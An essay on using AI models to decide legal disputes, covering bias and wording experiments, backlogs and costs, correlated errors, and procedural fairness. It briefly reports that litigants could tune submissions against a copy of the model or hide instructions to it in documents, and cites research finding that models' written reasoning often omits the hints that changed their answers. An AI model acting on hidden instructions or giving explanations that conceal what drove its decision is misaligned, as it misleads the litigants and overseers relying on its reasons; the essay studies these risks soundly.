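| Judge E | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Mean for the five judges | 7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Program | 7 | 0 | 2 |

The program gets a perfect score when measured by distance from the average sentence, even though it reproduces the prejudice exactly. Judge A ties for the worst score despite being among the closest to the just sentence. This kind of test rewards agreement with judges, so it measures consistency and can't detect an injustice that most of them share.

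Perry and his co-authors call the average a conservative benchmark, and the last column of the table partly supports this. The program is 2 years from the just sentence, while the judges are 2.4 years away on average. Whatever the just sentence is, the average of several sentences can never be further from it than those sentences are on average. A defendant who doesn't know which judge he will get therefore has something to gain from a machine that always gives the average. But he would gain as much from a printed table of average sentences, and with either he would lose the chance of getting Judge A.

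### When the wording, the order or the lawyer changes

The deposit scheme might ask a model "Is this stain damage, yes or no?" or "Is this stain ordinary wear, yes or no?" If the model answers "yes" to both, the result depends on which question the form's drafter chose. Researchers have looked for this weakness mainly in questions about what words in a contract or statute mean to ordinary people. The subject drew attention after Kevin Newsom, an American appeal judge, considered a dispute about a contractor's insurance and asked AI models whether "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline.

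The legal scholar Jonathan Choi reworded each of five such questions 2,000 times and found that the models' answers depended considerably on the wording. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes his test and reports a broader one. The researchers used 138 invented insurance disputes, for which 1,338 people had already given their answers, to test GPT-4 and 14 models whose developers had published the underlying files. They asked each question in nine forms. One ended "yes or no?", another ended "no or yes?", and others asked whether the model disagreed that the policy covered the loss. These small changes could lead to very different conclusions, and the models' answers were at best moderately correlated with people's.

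GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the test didn't let the models reason before answering. The researchers added a cue such as "Final answer is:" and measured how likely the model was to continue with "yes" or "no". A court would presumably let a model reason first, which might make its answer more stable. In contrast to Choi, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that different models, with different settings and rephrased prompts, gave similar answers and disagreed less than people did.

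Even a stable answer might not be the one ordinary people would give. According to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges*, a researcher named Chen put more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found that the models didn't interpret texts as people do. Pruss and Allen argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that a judge who asks a model what a word means still has discretion over which model to ask, how to phrase the question and what to do with the answer.

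The order of the evidence can also affect a language model's judgments. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on simplified criminal cases in which the incriminating evidence came before or after the evidence of innocence. The order clearly affected GPT-4o's judgments and affected GPT-5.2's less. Rewriting the prompt according to current advice didn't reliably remove the effect. Human judges are susceptible to the same influence, so this result is no reason to prefer them to language models.

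Judges should be open to persuasion, because a judge whom no argument can move isn't giving either side a hearing, but one who always sides with the cleverer lawyer isn't really judging the case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) set out to measure where models fall between these extremes. They chose 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They had some models write arguments of varying quality for each side, and others decide the cases after reading them.

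The law and the facts stayed the same, so if a model's decision changed when a stronger advocate replaced a weaker one, the advocate had caused the change. Suttle and Lillis also examined whether legal content or rhetorical form persuaded the models, and whether the order of the arguments mattered. They cite earlier research in which larger models, and models that reason before answering, were harder to persuade.

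In the deposit case, the landlord might have an agent who writes these submissions every week, while the tenant writes one in her life. A model that favours polished writing would favour the landlord, though human decision-makers may do the same. The tenant could ask a language model to write her submission, which might narrow the gap unless the landlord can pay for a better model.

### Bias for and against particular people

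Researchers can test a model for bias by changing one detail of a case and having the model decide it again, which is impossible in a real courtroom. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. The researchers altered details that should make no legal difference, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity or education, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. For each detail, they left out crimes where it was legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They tested 16 models on the resulting 177,100 versions.

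The researchers measured bias and inconsistency in the models' sentences. They counted a model as inconsistent whenever an irrelevant change to a case altered the sentence in either direction. They also checked whether a model's sentences were further from the courts' actual sentences for some groups than for others. They found all three problems across the models, and the bias was strongest for demographic facts.

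Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones tended to be more biased, as one would expect if the real sentences were biased and the models had learned to imitate them. This is another reason not to treat closeness to human judges as a measure of fairness. More consistent models also tended to be more biased, so a court that picked the most consistent model might get a more biased one.

The study is strong evidence that these models fall short of equal treatment, but it doesn't show that they are worse than judges, because no judge sentenced the altered cases.

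*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) compares language models with people, using results from earlier studies as the human benchmark. Liu tested five models from 2025: two versions of ChatGPT 5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one scenario, a student lends a classmate her iPad, and the classmate either returns it or breaks it. The breakage has no bearing on the student's character, but people rate the student about half a point more moral on a nine-point scale when the iPad is broken. The models raised their ratings by between 0.5 and 1.9 points.

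Prestige generally influenced the models less than it influences people. People made a prestigious company pay three times as much as an ordinary one for the same discrimination. Four of the models made it pay between 1.6 and 2.1 times as much, and Gemini about three times. In a death-penalty case, the models' answers changed by at most 0.6 points on a ten-point scale when an expert witness came from Yale rather than Ohio State, compared with 1.5 points for people. When the defendant was a doctor instead of a receptionist, DeepSeek added about a year to the sentence, more than people do, while the other models that answered showed little difference.

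Liu used only about ten valid answers per prompt, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, and rating a victim's character isn't the same as reaching a verdict. But the spread of the answers goes against the usual finding that models are consistent. Gemini's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Claude gave no usable answer in several scenarios, sometimes because it refused, and a court can't refuse to decide a case because the subject is unpleasant.

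### From short cases to real ones

Differences between the tasks help explain why GPT-5 got a perfect score while several 2025 models failed the Polish appeal chamber's exam. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions and a written part in which candidates have 120 minutes to analyse the facts of a case. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* reports that GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, some of them with a search system to find the relevant law. None passed the written part, where they cited the wrong provisions and argued badly. In the car accident case given to GPT-5, the experimenters had already isolated the legal question, and there were two possible answers. The models in the exam were also older than GPT-5, and their training data probably covered Polish procurement law less well than American accident law.

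When other models graded the written exam answers, their marks often differed from those of the official examiners. A court that used one model to check another's judgments could therefore be falsely reassured.

Most of the experiments, like the car accident case, use short written descriptions in which the facts are settled. In the deposit case, the parties dispute the facts, and in the detention case, the judge can notice that the defendant's answer is vague and ask again. The results for GPT-5 and GPT-4o don't show how well a model would question a witness or notice that a document is missing from the file.

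The parties in these experiments also have nothing to gain. A real landlord who knew which model the scheme used could test his submission on a copy of it and rewrite it until the copy ruled for him. Purushothama and colleagues warn that interested parties could exploit a model's sensitivity to wording in this way. A landlord can try to manipulate a human adjudicator too, but he can't privately test drafts on her first. He might also hide instructions to the model in a document.

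The models' training text may also have included discussions of some of the cases, because both experiments that Posner and Saran reused were public before OpenAI released the models they tested. Liu changed names, settings and numbers to reduce this risk.

The most recent models in these studies are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and developers have since released stronger ones. Those may do better, but newer models have not clearly improved on every weakness. The order of the evidence affected GPT-5.2 less than GPT-4o, but Hu and colleagues found no significant link between a model's fairness and its release date or size.

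A deposit scheme could run a more realistic test than any of these. It could have a model and several adjudicators separately decide a few hundred closed disputes, using all the original photographs and emails. It could then change the parties' names, reword the submissions, and pay experienced letting agents to try to trick the model. The tenants and landlords would already have their money, so mistakes would hurt nobody. A similar test on old detention files would miss the defendant's answers to the judge's questions, and a test on live cases would risk keeping someone in jail by mistake.

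## What would automated adjudication save, and what would its errors cost?

A machine that decided cases no better than people might still be worth using if it were much faster and cheaper. How much it could save depends on why courts are slow and expensive now, and the time judges spend deciding cases is only one reason.

### The backlog

The Crown Court tries serious crimes in England and Wales, usually before a judge and jury. On 30 June 2026 it had 80,829 open cases, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026), more than twice the 38,341 it had at the end of 2019. At the end of 2025, about a quarter of the open cases (21,002) had been open for a year or more, according to the Law Society's *Mounting court backlogs continue to deny fair justice for all* (2026). The backlog fell in the first quarter of 2026, which the Criminal Bar Association welcomed in *Crown Court Backlogs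 Stabilise* (2026) as the first quarterly fall since 2023. By the end of June, though, it was higher than at the end of 2025.

The court completed 114,490 cases in 2025, up from 97,373 in 2019, but new cases rose from 102,487 to 120,693 over the same period. At its 2025 pace, the court would need more than eight months to clear the backlog even if no new cases arrived.

Automated adjudication would probably do little about this, so the most alarming British figures on delay are a weak argument for machine judges. Juries decide whether defendants are guilty, and much of the delay comes before they hear anything. In 2025, a quarter of Crown Court trials were "ineffective", meaning they did not go ahead as planned and needed a new date. A faster verdict doesn't help when a witness or barrister hasn't turned up. Hilborne (2026) reported in *Sales* that Lord Sales, the deputy president of the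 UK Supreme Court, is open to experiments with AI decisions in some fields but thinks serious criminal cases are "plainly a very different matter".

India's courts also have a very large backlog. According to The New Indian Express' *Round-the-clock justice*, Supreme Court judge Joymalya Bagchi has suggested handling the simplest part of it with AI-powered divorce courts, open day and night, for couples who both want the divorce. These cases leave little to adjudicate, so a machine could free judges for harder ones without deciding much itself. The risk is that one spouse agreed under pressure, which a judge might notice in person but which might not show on a form.

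### When the alternative is no hearing

The case for automation is stronger for small civil claims, because many people with good claims never bring them. In *AI and Civil Justice*, the Supreme Court judge Briggs (2026) recalled that his 2016 review of the civil courts in England and Wales had found their main weakness to be poor access for people with small and moderate claims. Lawyers cost too much relative to the sums at stake, and a claimant who lost might also have to pay the other side's legal costs. If a lawyer would charge the tenant £1,200 to recover her £900, she would lose money by hiring one even if she were certain to win, unless the landlord had to pay the fee.

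Nobody knows exactly how many claims people abandon. Vos (2026), in *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, put the number of disputes in England and Wales at some 15 million a year, and the Ministry of Justice (2026) counted 1,148,962 civil judgments in 2025, about one for every 13 disputes. The two figures measure different things, since many disputes end in a sensible settlement and a court can enter judgment without a hearing if the defendant never replies. Still, the gap is so large that courts evidently deal with only a small share of disputes.

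Suppose 1,000 tenants are owed money and all of them give up their claims. A machine that got 15% of these cases wrong would still award 850 tenants what they were owed. It would also wrongly award money to some tenants with bad claims, at their landlords' expense.

This comparison is fair only if people would otherwise get no hearing, but a government could instead pay for more adjudicators. Briggs doubts that it will. Ten years ago the civil courts made an operating surplus of about £100 million a year, which might have paid for more judges and staff, but the surplus disappeared in the pandemic and has not returned. Taxpayers would now have to fund any expansion, and he expects them to give priority to the criminal courts.

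Vos predicts that people will want machines to decide their minor disputes once they understand how much faster and cheaper it would be. He expects most people to accept a rougher solution for a dispute about £50 than for one about millions. He also thinks acceptance will at first depend on agreement between the parties but will soon become automatic for routine cases. Briggs similarly guesses that the average taxpayer may be happy for a robot to decide a dispute about a second-hand kettle but would want a human where liberty, a home or access to children was at risk.

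Both are predictions by senior judges, and neither judge cites a survey. Vos does point to eBay, which claims to resolve 60 million disputes a year, free of charge and within 48 hours of referral. This is good evidence that people will use a quick online process for small purchases, but weaker evidence about machine judges, because Vos doesn't say how many of the 60 million a machine decided, and a buyer who trusts a shop's complaints process may expect more from a court. The £900 deposit falls between the kettle and the home. Losing it is a nuisance for a tenant with savings, but a tenant who needs it to rent her next flat may be left with nowhere to live.

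### More claims, written by AI

AI may also give courts more cases to decide. Someone with a grievance and no lawyer can describe it to a language model and get back a passable legal claim, free or for a small subscription. Briggs expects a "tsunami" of small and moderate claims as a result. The model drafts a claim in seconds, but court staff and judges take far longer just to read it, so better access to the courts could lengthen the queue. Lord Sales said in November 2026 that the surge had already begun, according to *AI искове, AI съдия*, a Bulgarian report of his remarks.

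The evidence so far is suggestive. The Law Society Gazette (2026) reported a conference anecdote about a large corporation whose employment claims had risen from 1,000 to 10,000 in a year. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reported that new single claims in British employment tribunals were 28% higher in April to June 2026 than a year earlier. But claims can rise for many reasons, and the judges described the evidence that AI was making claims more complicated as anecdotal. Law360's *Property Lawyers Battle Flood Of AI-Generated Claims* reported property lawyers' accounts of a surge in long and often meritless challenges, including disputes between landlords and tenants, though lawyers who have to answer such claims may not be the best judges of their merit.

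A claim that someone brings only because AI made it possible may be a good one that they couldn't previously afford to bring. Vos told an Australian audience that lawyers had "no choice" but to embrace the technology, and Neilson (2026), in *‘Work with the grain’*, listed access to justice among his reasons. A surge in claims puts the same pressure on a court's staff whether the claims are good or bad, but only bad claims are a reason to discourage people from claiming.

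Courts have several ways to respond. Rose (2026) reports in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* that Lord Justice Birss, who is due to succeed Vos as head of civil justice, has suggested a strict page limit for people who present their own cases. A limit would save reading time but wouldn't reduce the number of claims. Raising court fees would reduce that number, but Briggs rejects that option, citing the Supreme Court's 2017 *Unison* decision. Lord Thomas, a former head of the judiciary, told the conference reported in the Law Society Gazette that AI could help "control the avalanche".

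Briggs thinks that courts will have to use AI and that using it only for summaries, research and proofreading won't save enough time. A calculation supports him. If a judge spends an hour on each small claim, including 15 minutes on tasks AI could do instantly, using AI for those tasks would let the judge decide a third more claims in a day. If the number of claims doubled, the queue would still grow. To save much more time, AI would have to take over some of the other 45 minutes, which include deciding the claim.

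### What courts and arbitrators use now

Most AI now used in courts is decision support. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) reports that the UK's senior judiciary has said AI is meant to support judges' decisions, not replace them. The judiciary's trials include summarising documents and transcribing speech. Briggs mentions a tax tribunal judge who openly said he had used AI to help produce a decision. Vos described AI in China as informing judges, who then decide. Estonia's justice ministry has denied that the country built a "robot judge", despite its reputation for having done so.

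Brazil has a much stronger reason to automate. Briggs puts its backlog at about 80 million cases and cites a study finding that its judges average nine decisions per working day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than an hour for each, including reading the file. Brazilian judges may use AI tools provided by the courts or, under stricter conditions, commercial ones. A judge with so little time has an obvious motive to accept an AI draft without much checking, so people may be doing less of the deciding than the rules suggest.

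The American Arbitration Association has gone further by offering an AI arbitrator. Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept someone else's decision, called an award. The Association claims that its AI arbitrator lowers costs by 35 to 45% and takes 20 to 25% less time. But the AI arbitrator had reportedly issued no award by March 2026, so these percentages are better read as a forecast. Even if they are right, the savings are modest for a machine that can read a file in seconds. Much of the remaining time may be spent waiting for the parties to send in their evidence.

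Lord Sales has suggested a different arrangement, in which AI makes the first decision and a human court can review it. He thought this might suit planning, regulation and welfare, where specialist officials already make first decisions under court supervision, and he named low-value civil disputes as another possible area for experiment. Vos has raised the possibility of machine decisions with appeals to human judges, but he warned that it would be hard to know where to draw the lines. He also sees a problem with letting judges use a machine's advice to decide cases, because people would have to spend time and money checking the advice.

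### Adding up the costs

The total cost of a system of adjudication includes what people lose by waiting and what they lose through wrong decisions, as well as what the system costs to run:

**total cost = number of claims × (cost of deciding + cost of delay + error rate × harm per error)**

The following example, with invented numbers, applies this to 100,000 deposit claims. A human adjudicator costs £60 per claim, takes six weeks and gets 10% of claims wrong. A machine costs £3 per claim, takes one week and gets 15% wrong. Each week of waiting costs the parties £5 between them, and each wrong decision does £300 of harm. The harm is less than the £900 in dispute because the landlord gains whatever the tenant wrongly loses. The £300 represents the hardship to the loser and the encouragement to other people with bad claims.

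In the third column, the machine decides first and any dissatisfied party can ask for an adjudicator. Parties ask for one in 20,000 claims, including 7,000 of the 15,000 that the machine got wrong. The adjudicators, who are still wrong 10% of the time, correct 6,300 of those errors but wrongly overturn 1,300 correct decisions. The total number of wrong decisions is then 10,000.

| | Adjudicator | Machine | Machine, then adjudicator on request |
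|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of deciding | £6.0m | £0.3m | £1.5m |
| Cost of delay | £3.0m | £0.5m | £1.1m |
| Cost of errors | £3.0m | £4.5m | £3.0m |
| Total | £12.0m | £5.3m | £5.6m |
| Wrong decisions | 10,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 |

Using the machine alone is cheapest, but adding review on request can avoid 5,000 wrong decisions for another £0.3 million. This works because people who have been wronged are more likely to ask for review. If tenants found the request form confusing and only landlords used it, the average error rate might still fall while the system became less fair to tenants.

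With these numbers, the machine alone could get 37% of claims wrong before its total cost matched that of the adjudicators. Few people would accept a tribunal that was wrong more than a third of the time, even if it was quick. One explanation is that £300 is too low, since people would stop trusting such a tribunal and its decisions would stop settling disputes. A larger figure could account for those effects. Another explanation is that the tenant has a right to a competent decision, which the convenience of other claimants can't outweigh and a cost sum can't include.

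Who gains and who loses also matters. The scheme saves on adjudicators' fees and most parties get an answer sooner, but the extra losses fall on the people whose cases the machine decides wrongly. The scheme could afford to compensate them out of its savings, but it usually wouldn't know who they were.

The machine in the example saves £82 per claim on deciding and delay but makes five more errors per hundred claims, so it stops being cheaper once each error does more than £1,640 of harm. Needlessly jailing the robbery defendant for several weeks, at the risk of his job, would surely do more harm than that. But high stakes favour the more accurate decider, whether human or machine. If an algorithm could reduce needless jailing as much as Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations suggested, preventing that harm would be worth far more than any saving in judges' salaries.

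The number of claims may also change. If a free and instant process attracted 200,000 claims, the machine's total cost would rise to £10.6 million and most of the saving would disappear. But the additional claimants would receive decisions they couldn't get before, so a complete calculation would include a cost for the good claims that people abandon under the present system.

Human review also becomes harder to sustain after some years. Lord Sales pointed out that lawyers learn judgment by doing routine work, and that a legal system that gives that work to machines may run out of people able to check them. He expects a smaller group of lawyers and judges to need more intensive training, some of it without AI. If this raised the price of each review in the example from £60 to £100, the third arrangement would cost £6.4 million, still little more than half the cost of using adjudicators for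 everything. Finding the adjudicators would be harder than paying them, because the scheme would by then need only about a fifth as many and would have stopped giving new ones easy cases to learn on.

### One fault, many wrong decisions

The table weights every error equally, but 10,000 human errors and 10,000 machine errors can be distributed very differently. If each human decision has its own 10% chance of being wrong, 100,000 decisions will usually contain between about 9,800 and 10,200 errors. These will be scattered across landlords and tenants, and different adjudicators will make different mistakes. A machine's errors are more likely to be correlated, so when it gets one case wrong, it tends to get similar cases wrong too.

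Suppose the deposit scheme's software treats a photograph's upload date as the date it was taken. Tenants who photographed a stain when they moved in, but uploaded the picture only when the dispute began, would seem to have no evidence that the stain was already there. If 5,000 tenants a year depend on such photographs, all of them may lose. A human adjudicator could make the same mistake, but her colleagues would probably not all make it, and a tenant who explained the date might persuade her.

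The machine repeats the fault because it decides similar cases the same way. Variation among judges is unfair to the person who draws a harsh one, but it also limits how many people suffer from any one judge's misunderstanding. Several competing systems would reduce this danger, since a fault in one would affect only the claims it decided, but a tenant's result would again depend partly on which system decided their claim.

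A court that automated its decisions would risk applying one mistake to everyone in the same position, a danger shown by two well-known failures in public administration, Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS fraud system. Government agencies rather than courts ran those systems, and neither used a modern language model, so they do not show how often such a model would misjudge a deposit dispute. *AI искове, AI съдия* also describes a risk that a legal system increasingly dependent on AI would be exposed to any distortion in the algorithms, including distortions from their training data.

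Human errors are not always independent either. Judges may share a prejudice, and in the anchoring experiments the same irrelevant number pushed many of them in the same direction. Adjudicators who had all learned from the same mistaken training manual would repeat its errors. The difference from software is one of degree, but it affects which safeguards work. A panel of three adjudicators can outvote one member who misreads a photograph's date, but three copies of the same software would all misread it the same way. A different model might catch the error if its developers hadn't made the same mistake.

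Defenders of automation can reply that a repeated fault is easier to correct. Once somebody discovers the mistake about dates, the scheme can fix the software, run every stored claim again and compensate each tenant whose result changes. Finding the adjudicators' 10,000 scattered errors would require paying other adjudicators to reconsider all 100,000 claims, and they would make mistakes of their own.

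The reply is right about what happens after the fault is discovered, but someone has to discover it first. Each tenant sees only her own decision, and she can't tell from one case whether the software was faulty or she simply lost. If 1% of the 5,000 complain, the scheme receives 50 complaints in a year, mixed in with complaints from everyone else who lost. A tenant who has lost £900 may also have more urgent problems to deal with than a possible software fault.

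Regular checks are more reliable than complaints. If the fault affects 5% of claims, a random sample of 100 files has a 99% chance of containing at least one example. If it affects only one claim in a thousand, perhaps because it arises only in an unusual type of tenancy, the chance is about 10%. The person who reads the file must also be able to recognise the mistake. Lord Sales considers the gradual loss of that ability a greater long-term danger than the wrong answers.

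It matters how quickly a fault is found, because the machine keeps deciding claims in the meantime. At 5,000 affected claims a year, a fault found after four weeks has harmed fewer than 400 tenants, and one found after two years has harmed 10,000. The scheme can limit the damage by testing the software on old claims before using it, keeping every file, and having people independently decide a random sample each week. In the example, these precautions could cost several million pounds a year and the machine would still be cheaper than the adjudicators.

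The reply is fairly convincing for deposits if the scheme actually looks for faults and reopens the decisions it finds to be wrong, but it is much less convincing for pretrial detention. If a court's software counted every missed court date as an attempt to flee, the court could later correct the error and identify every defendant it had wrongly jailed, including those who had been in hospital that day, but it could release only those still in custody.

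## Does a fair hearing need a human listener and human reasons?

Even if a machine decided cases quickly, cheaply and accurately, people who lost could still complain that nobody had listened to them. This complaint combines two claims. One is that people feel fairly treated only if a human hears and decides their case, which researchers can test by asking them. The other is that people are actually treated fairly only if a human hears and decides their case. Surveys can't settle that, because people can be wrong about whether they were treated fairly.

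### Why people accept losing

Research on how people judge the way an authority reaches its decisions, known as procedural justice research, has found that people who think they had a fair hearing are more willing to accept the result, even if they lose. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2021), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, describe two explanations for this. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, whose work in the 1970s shaped the field, emphasised that speaking gives people some influence over the result. Tom Tyler and other researchers found that people value speaking even when it has little influence, because letting them speak acknowledges them as members of the community with a view of their own. Speaking doesn't help if they think the hearing is a sham. People also rate a procedure as fairer when the decider explains the result, and losers want an explanation more than winners do.

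An adjudicator who asks the tenant about her photographs and explains why they didn't persuade him may therefore leave her less resentful than one who sends only the result, even though she loses £900 in both cases.

### A hearing before a machine

Chen and colleagues tested whether a hearing before a machine has the same effect. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 Americans, who each read one story about a man called John. Depending on the story, he wanted a $2,500 refund for a damaged camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and he always lost. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision could be traced. In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. A traceable decision followed a flowchart that John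 could check, which is different from a judge's written reasons. The stories described both the human and the algorithm as very good at the job.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and on average they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points and a traceable decision by 0.31. A second experiment, in March 2021, gave 5,086 people only the bail story. The algorithm scored 0.58 points lower than the human, and a hearing and a traceable decision each added about 0.29.

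The researchers found no clear sign that either feature helped one kind of decider more than the other, so the effects in the second experiment can be added together. The table shows approximate ratings relative to those for a human who offers neither feature.

| | Neither | Hearing only | Hearing and traceable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | +0.29 | +0.58 |
| Algorithm | −0.58 | −0.29 | 0 |

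An algorithm that offers both features gets about the same rating as a human who offers neither. This is encouraging for a deposit scheme whose adjudicators decide on documents alone, because software could give every tenant a chance to speak at little extra cost. It is less encouraging for detention, where the judge already has to hold a hearing, so a machine that held one too would still be rated just as far below her.

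The gap was about as large for the camera as for the manslaughter sentence, although one might expect people to care more about having a human judge when prison is at stake. In the second experiment, beliefs about accuracy seemed to account for 29% of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for another 27%, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a say for only 2%. If these figures are right, evidence that a machine is accurate would improve its reputation more than a sympathetic manner would. But the figures depend on strong assumptions that the researchers couldn't check. For example, someone who simply dislikes the idea of a machine judge may rate it badly on accuracy, thoroughness and fairness alike.

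### Experiments since the arrival of chatbots

Few people had talked with a capable chatbot in 2021, so those ratings might have been out of date within a few years. Later experiments still find a preference for humans, but that preference can be easy to satisfy.

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three decisions by public authorities, about a refugee's transfer, a nursery place and a university place. When the authority gave no reasons, or only general ones, people rated automated decisions at least 0.47 points lower than human ones on a seven-point scale. When it gave reasons specific to the applicant, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. These reasons could be as short as a sentence telling a mother that none of the nurseries she had chosen had a free place. They also improved the ratings of human decisions, but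 by less.

The other recent experiments concern courts. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, a 2026 experiment with 264 participants, people rated a legal decision as less fair when they learned that an AI judge had made it, but rated a joint decision by a human and an AI about as fair as a human one. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) found the same with 7,651 people and decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Human review of the algorithm's recommendation, even a cursory one, closed the gap among white and conservative participants but only narrowed it among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human check makes a bad algorithmic process look legitimate.

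All these participants read about other people's cases. A tenant who has just lost £900 of her own might care more than they did about who decided the case, or she might care only about the money.

### What a survey can't show

Henning and Langenbach's experiment also shows why such ratings are poor evidence of whether a process is fair. One version of the letter gave no reason except that the authority had followed "the applicable regulations". This told the applicants in the stories nothing useful, and they were treated no better, but it raised the ratings by about 0.4 points for human decisions and 0.3 for automated ones. If an empty sentence or an inattentive judge can make people feel that a process is fair, a court could improve its ratings without becoming fairer.

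The second claim therefore needs an argument about what a hearing is for. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who thought adjudication is distinctive because it lets the parties take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. On this view, a hearing is genuine only if a good argument can change the result. A machine could sometimes meet that standard, for example if the tenant explains that she took her photograph when she moved in and uploaded it later, and the software then corrects its finding about the date. A human adjudicator who made up his mind before she spoke would fail it.

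Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher they cite, thinks hearings also show people respect by treating them as having their own perspective on how the law applies to them. A machine could respond correctly to everything the tenant says without respecting her in this sense. Whether that wrongs her depends on whether people have a right to be judged by a human. The objection is weaker if the human judge would never meet her and would read her file in ten minutes.

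### The reasons that decided the case

Suppose the tenant loses, and the explanation from the scheme's model is that the check-in inventory doesn't mention the stain. Suppose also that she would have won on the same inventory if she had written as fluently as the landlord's agent. The inventory may be a good legal reason for the decision, but her writing made the difference. She could keep arguing about the inventory and never learn that she needed to challenge the effect of her writing on the decision.

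The main argument that litigants are owed the considerations that actually decided their cases is that plausible reasons added afterwards, whether by a person or a system, don't let them find and correct the real mistake. In the lecture that the University of Chicago Law School summarised, the first obstacle Posner listed to replacing judges was that AI systems cannot reliably explain their own reasoning, because it is unclear whether the reasons they write are the ones that produced their decisions.

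The evidence so far supports him. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it reports what produced the answer. To test this, a team at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and checked whether models mentioned the hints that had changed their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

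Another Anthropic paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), compared a model's explanation with its internal workings. When the model added two numbers, one process estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools of adding the units and carrying the one.

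These experiments didn't involve judging, and models released since may give more faithful explanations. But the experiments on legal cases described earlier raise the same concern. When the order of the evidence or the defendant's sex changes a model's decision, a judgment that discusses only the law and the facts leaves out part of what caused the decision.

### Judges' reasons may not be the real ones either

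The obvious reply is that human judges also rationalise after the fact. The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao makes this argument in *Transparency at Sentencing*, which asks whether human judges are more transparent than algorithms. There is good evidence for it. Most of the lawyers in the dice experiment dismissed the number as irrelevant, and the judges in the war-crimes appeal left their sympathies out of their written reasons. If courts owe every litigant the true causes of the decision, they have always failed to provide them.

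This reply shows that people who make the argument from reasons can't simply compare machines with perfectly candid judges. It doesn't show that judges and machines are equally good at giving reasons. Some judges start writing a judgment, find that they can't justify the result, and change their minds. For them, writing the reasons is part of reaching the decision, even if other influences remain. In Katz and Zamir's experiments, asking for reasons affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. That is a point in favour of human judges, though the models were from 2024 and 2025.

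Machines have a different advantage. The scheme can check a machine's stated reason the way researchers test models for bias, by changing one detail of the case and running it again. If the tenant wins once her submission is in better English, or still loses without the inventory, the stated reason wasn't the whole explanation. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia quote Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors, who argue that algorithms offer a far greater opportunity to detect discrimination than human decisions do.

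But the tenant can't run these tests herself unless the scheme gives her access to the model, and she may not think of the right one. Somebody would have to test the system regularly and tell the people affected. If nobody does, the advantage is only theoretical, and she is left with an explanation that may be false and no person she can question about the decision. A judge's account may be false too, but someone can at least ask the judge about a point the written reasons ignored, and the judge may realise that she overlooked it.

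### The right answer for the wrong kind of reason

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) makes the more radical argument that AI judges would be objectionable even if they never made a mistake and their judgments matched a good judge's word for word.

He imagines two creatures that can predict judgments perfectly. The first is a Martian who knows the position of every particle and all the laws of physics, and uses them to work out what ink marks a human judge would have made on the page. The second is a "syntax monster", which makes the same prediction from patterns in earlier texts. Each issues its prediction as a ruling that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian's honest answer is about particles and the monster's is about patterns of words, and neither addresses whether Tom ought to pay.

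The argument has three premises, which use "normative" to mean concerned with what someone ought to do:

1. The basis of a human decision can easily include something normative, such as a rule, a precedent or a legal value, and it often does.
2. A legal decision whose basis includes nothing normative is undesirable.
3. The basis of an AI system's decision never includes anything normative, because such systems work from correlations.

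If all three are true, an AI judge's decisions are undesirable in a way that a human judge's need not be. The standard is deliberately low. A judge who mechanically applies a foolish rule still meets it, because "there is a rule that Tom must pay" is the right kind of answer, even if the rule is unjust. Ebrahimi Afrouzi is willing to assume that machines understand every word they write, so the argument doesn't depend on their being unconscious.

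People may object that the machine's judgment would contain reasons, since it matches the human one. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks persuasive written arguments are enough, regardless of how an AI judge reached its result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that a bystander could also write a good justification for the Martian's ruling, but the ruling would still rest on particles. He adds that the law often permits several outcomes, and one becomes the right one partly because an acceptable process produced it.

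This second point has some force in the detention case. If a curfew and detention are both defensible, and a model could write a convincing judgment for either, then a convincing judgment for detention gives the defendant little assurance that the model had a good reason to choose it. But a clever human judge could also write both judgments, so the point is a reason to care about how any judge, human or AI, reaches a decision.

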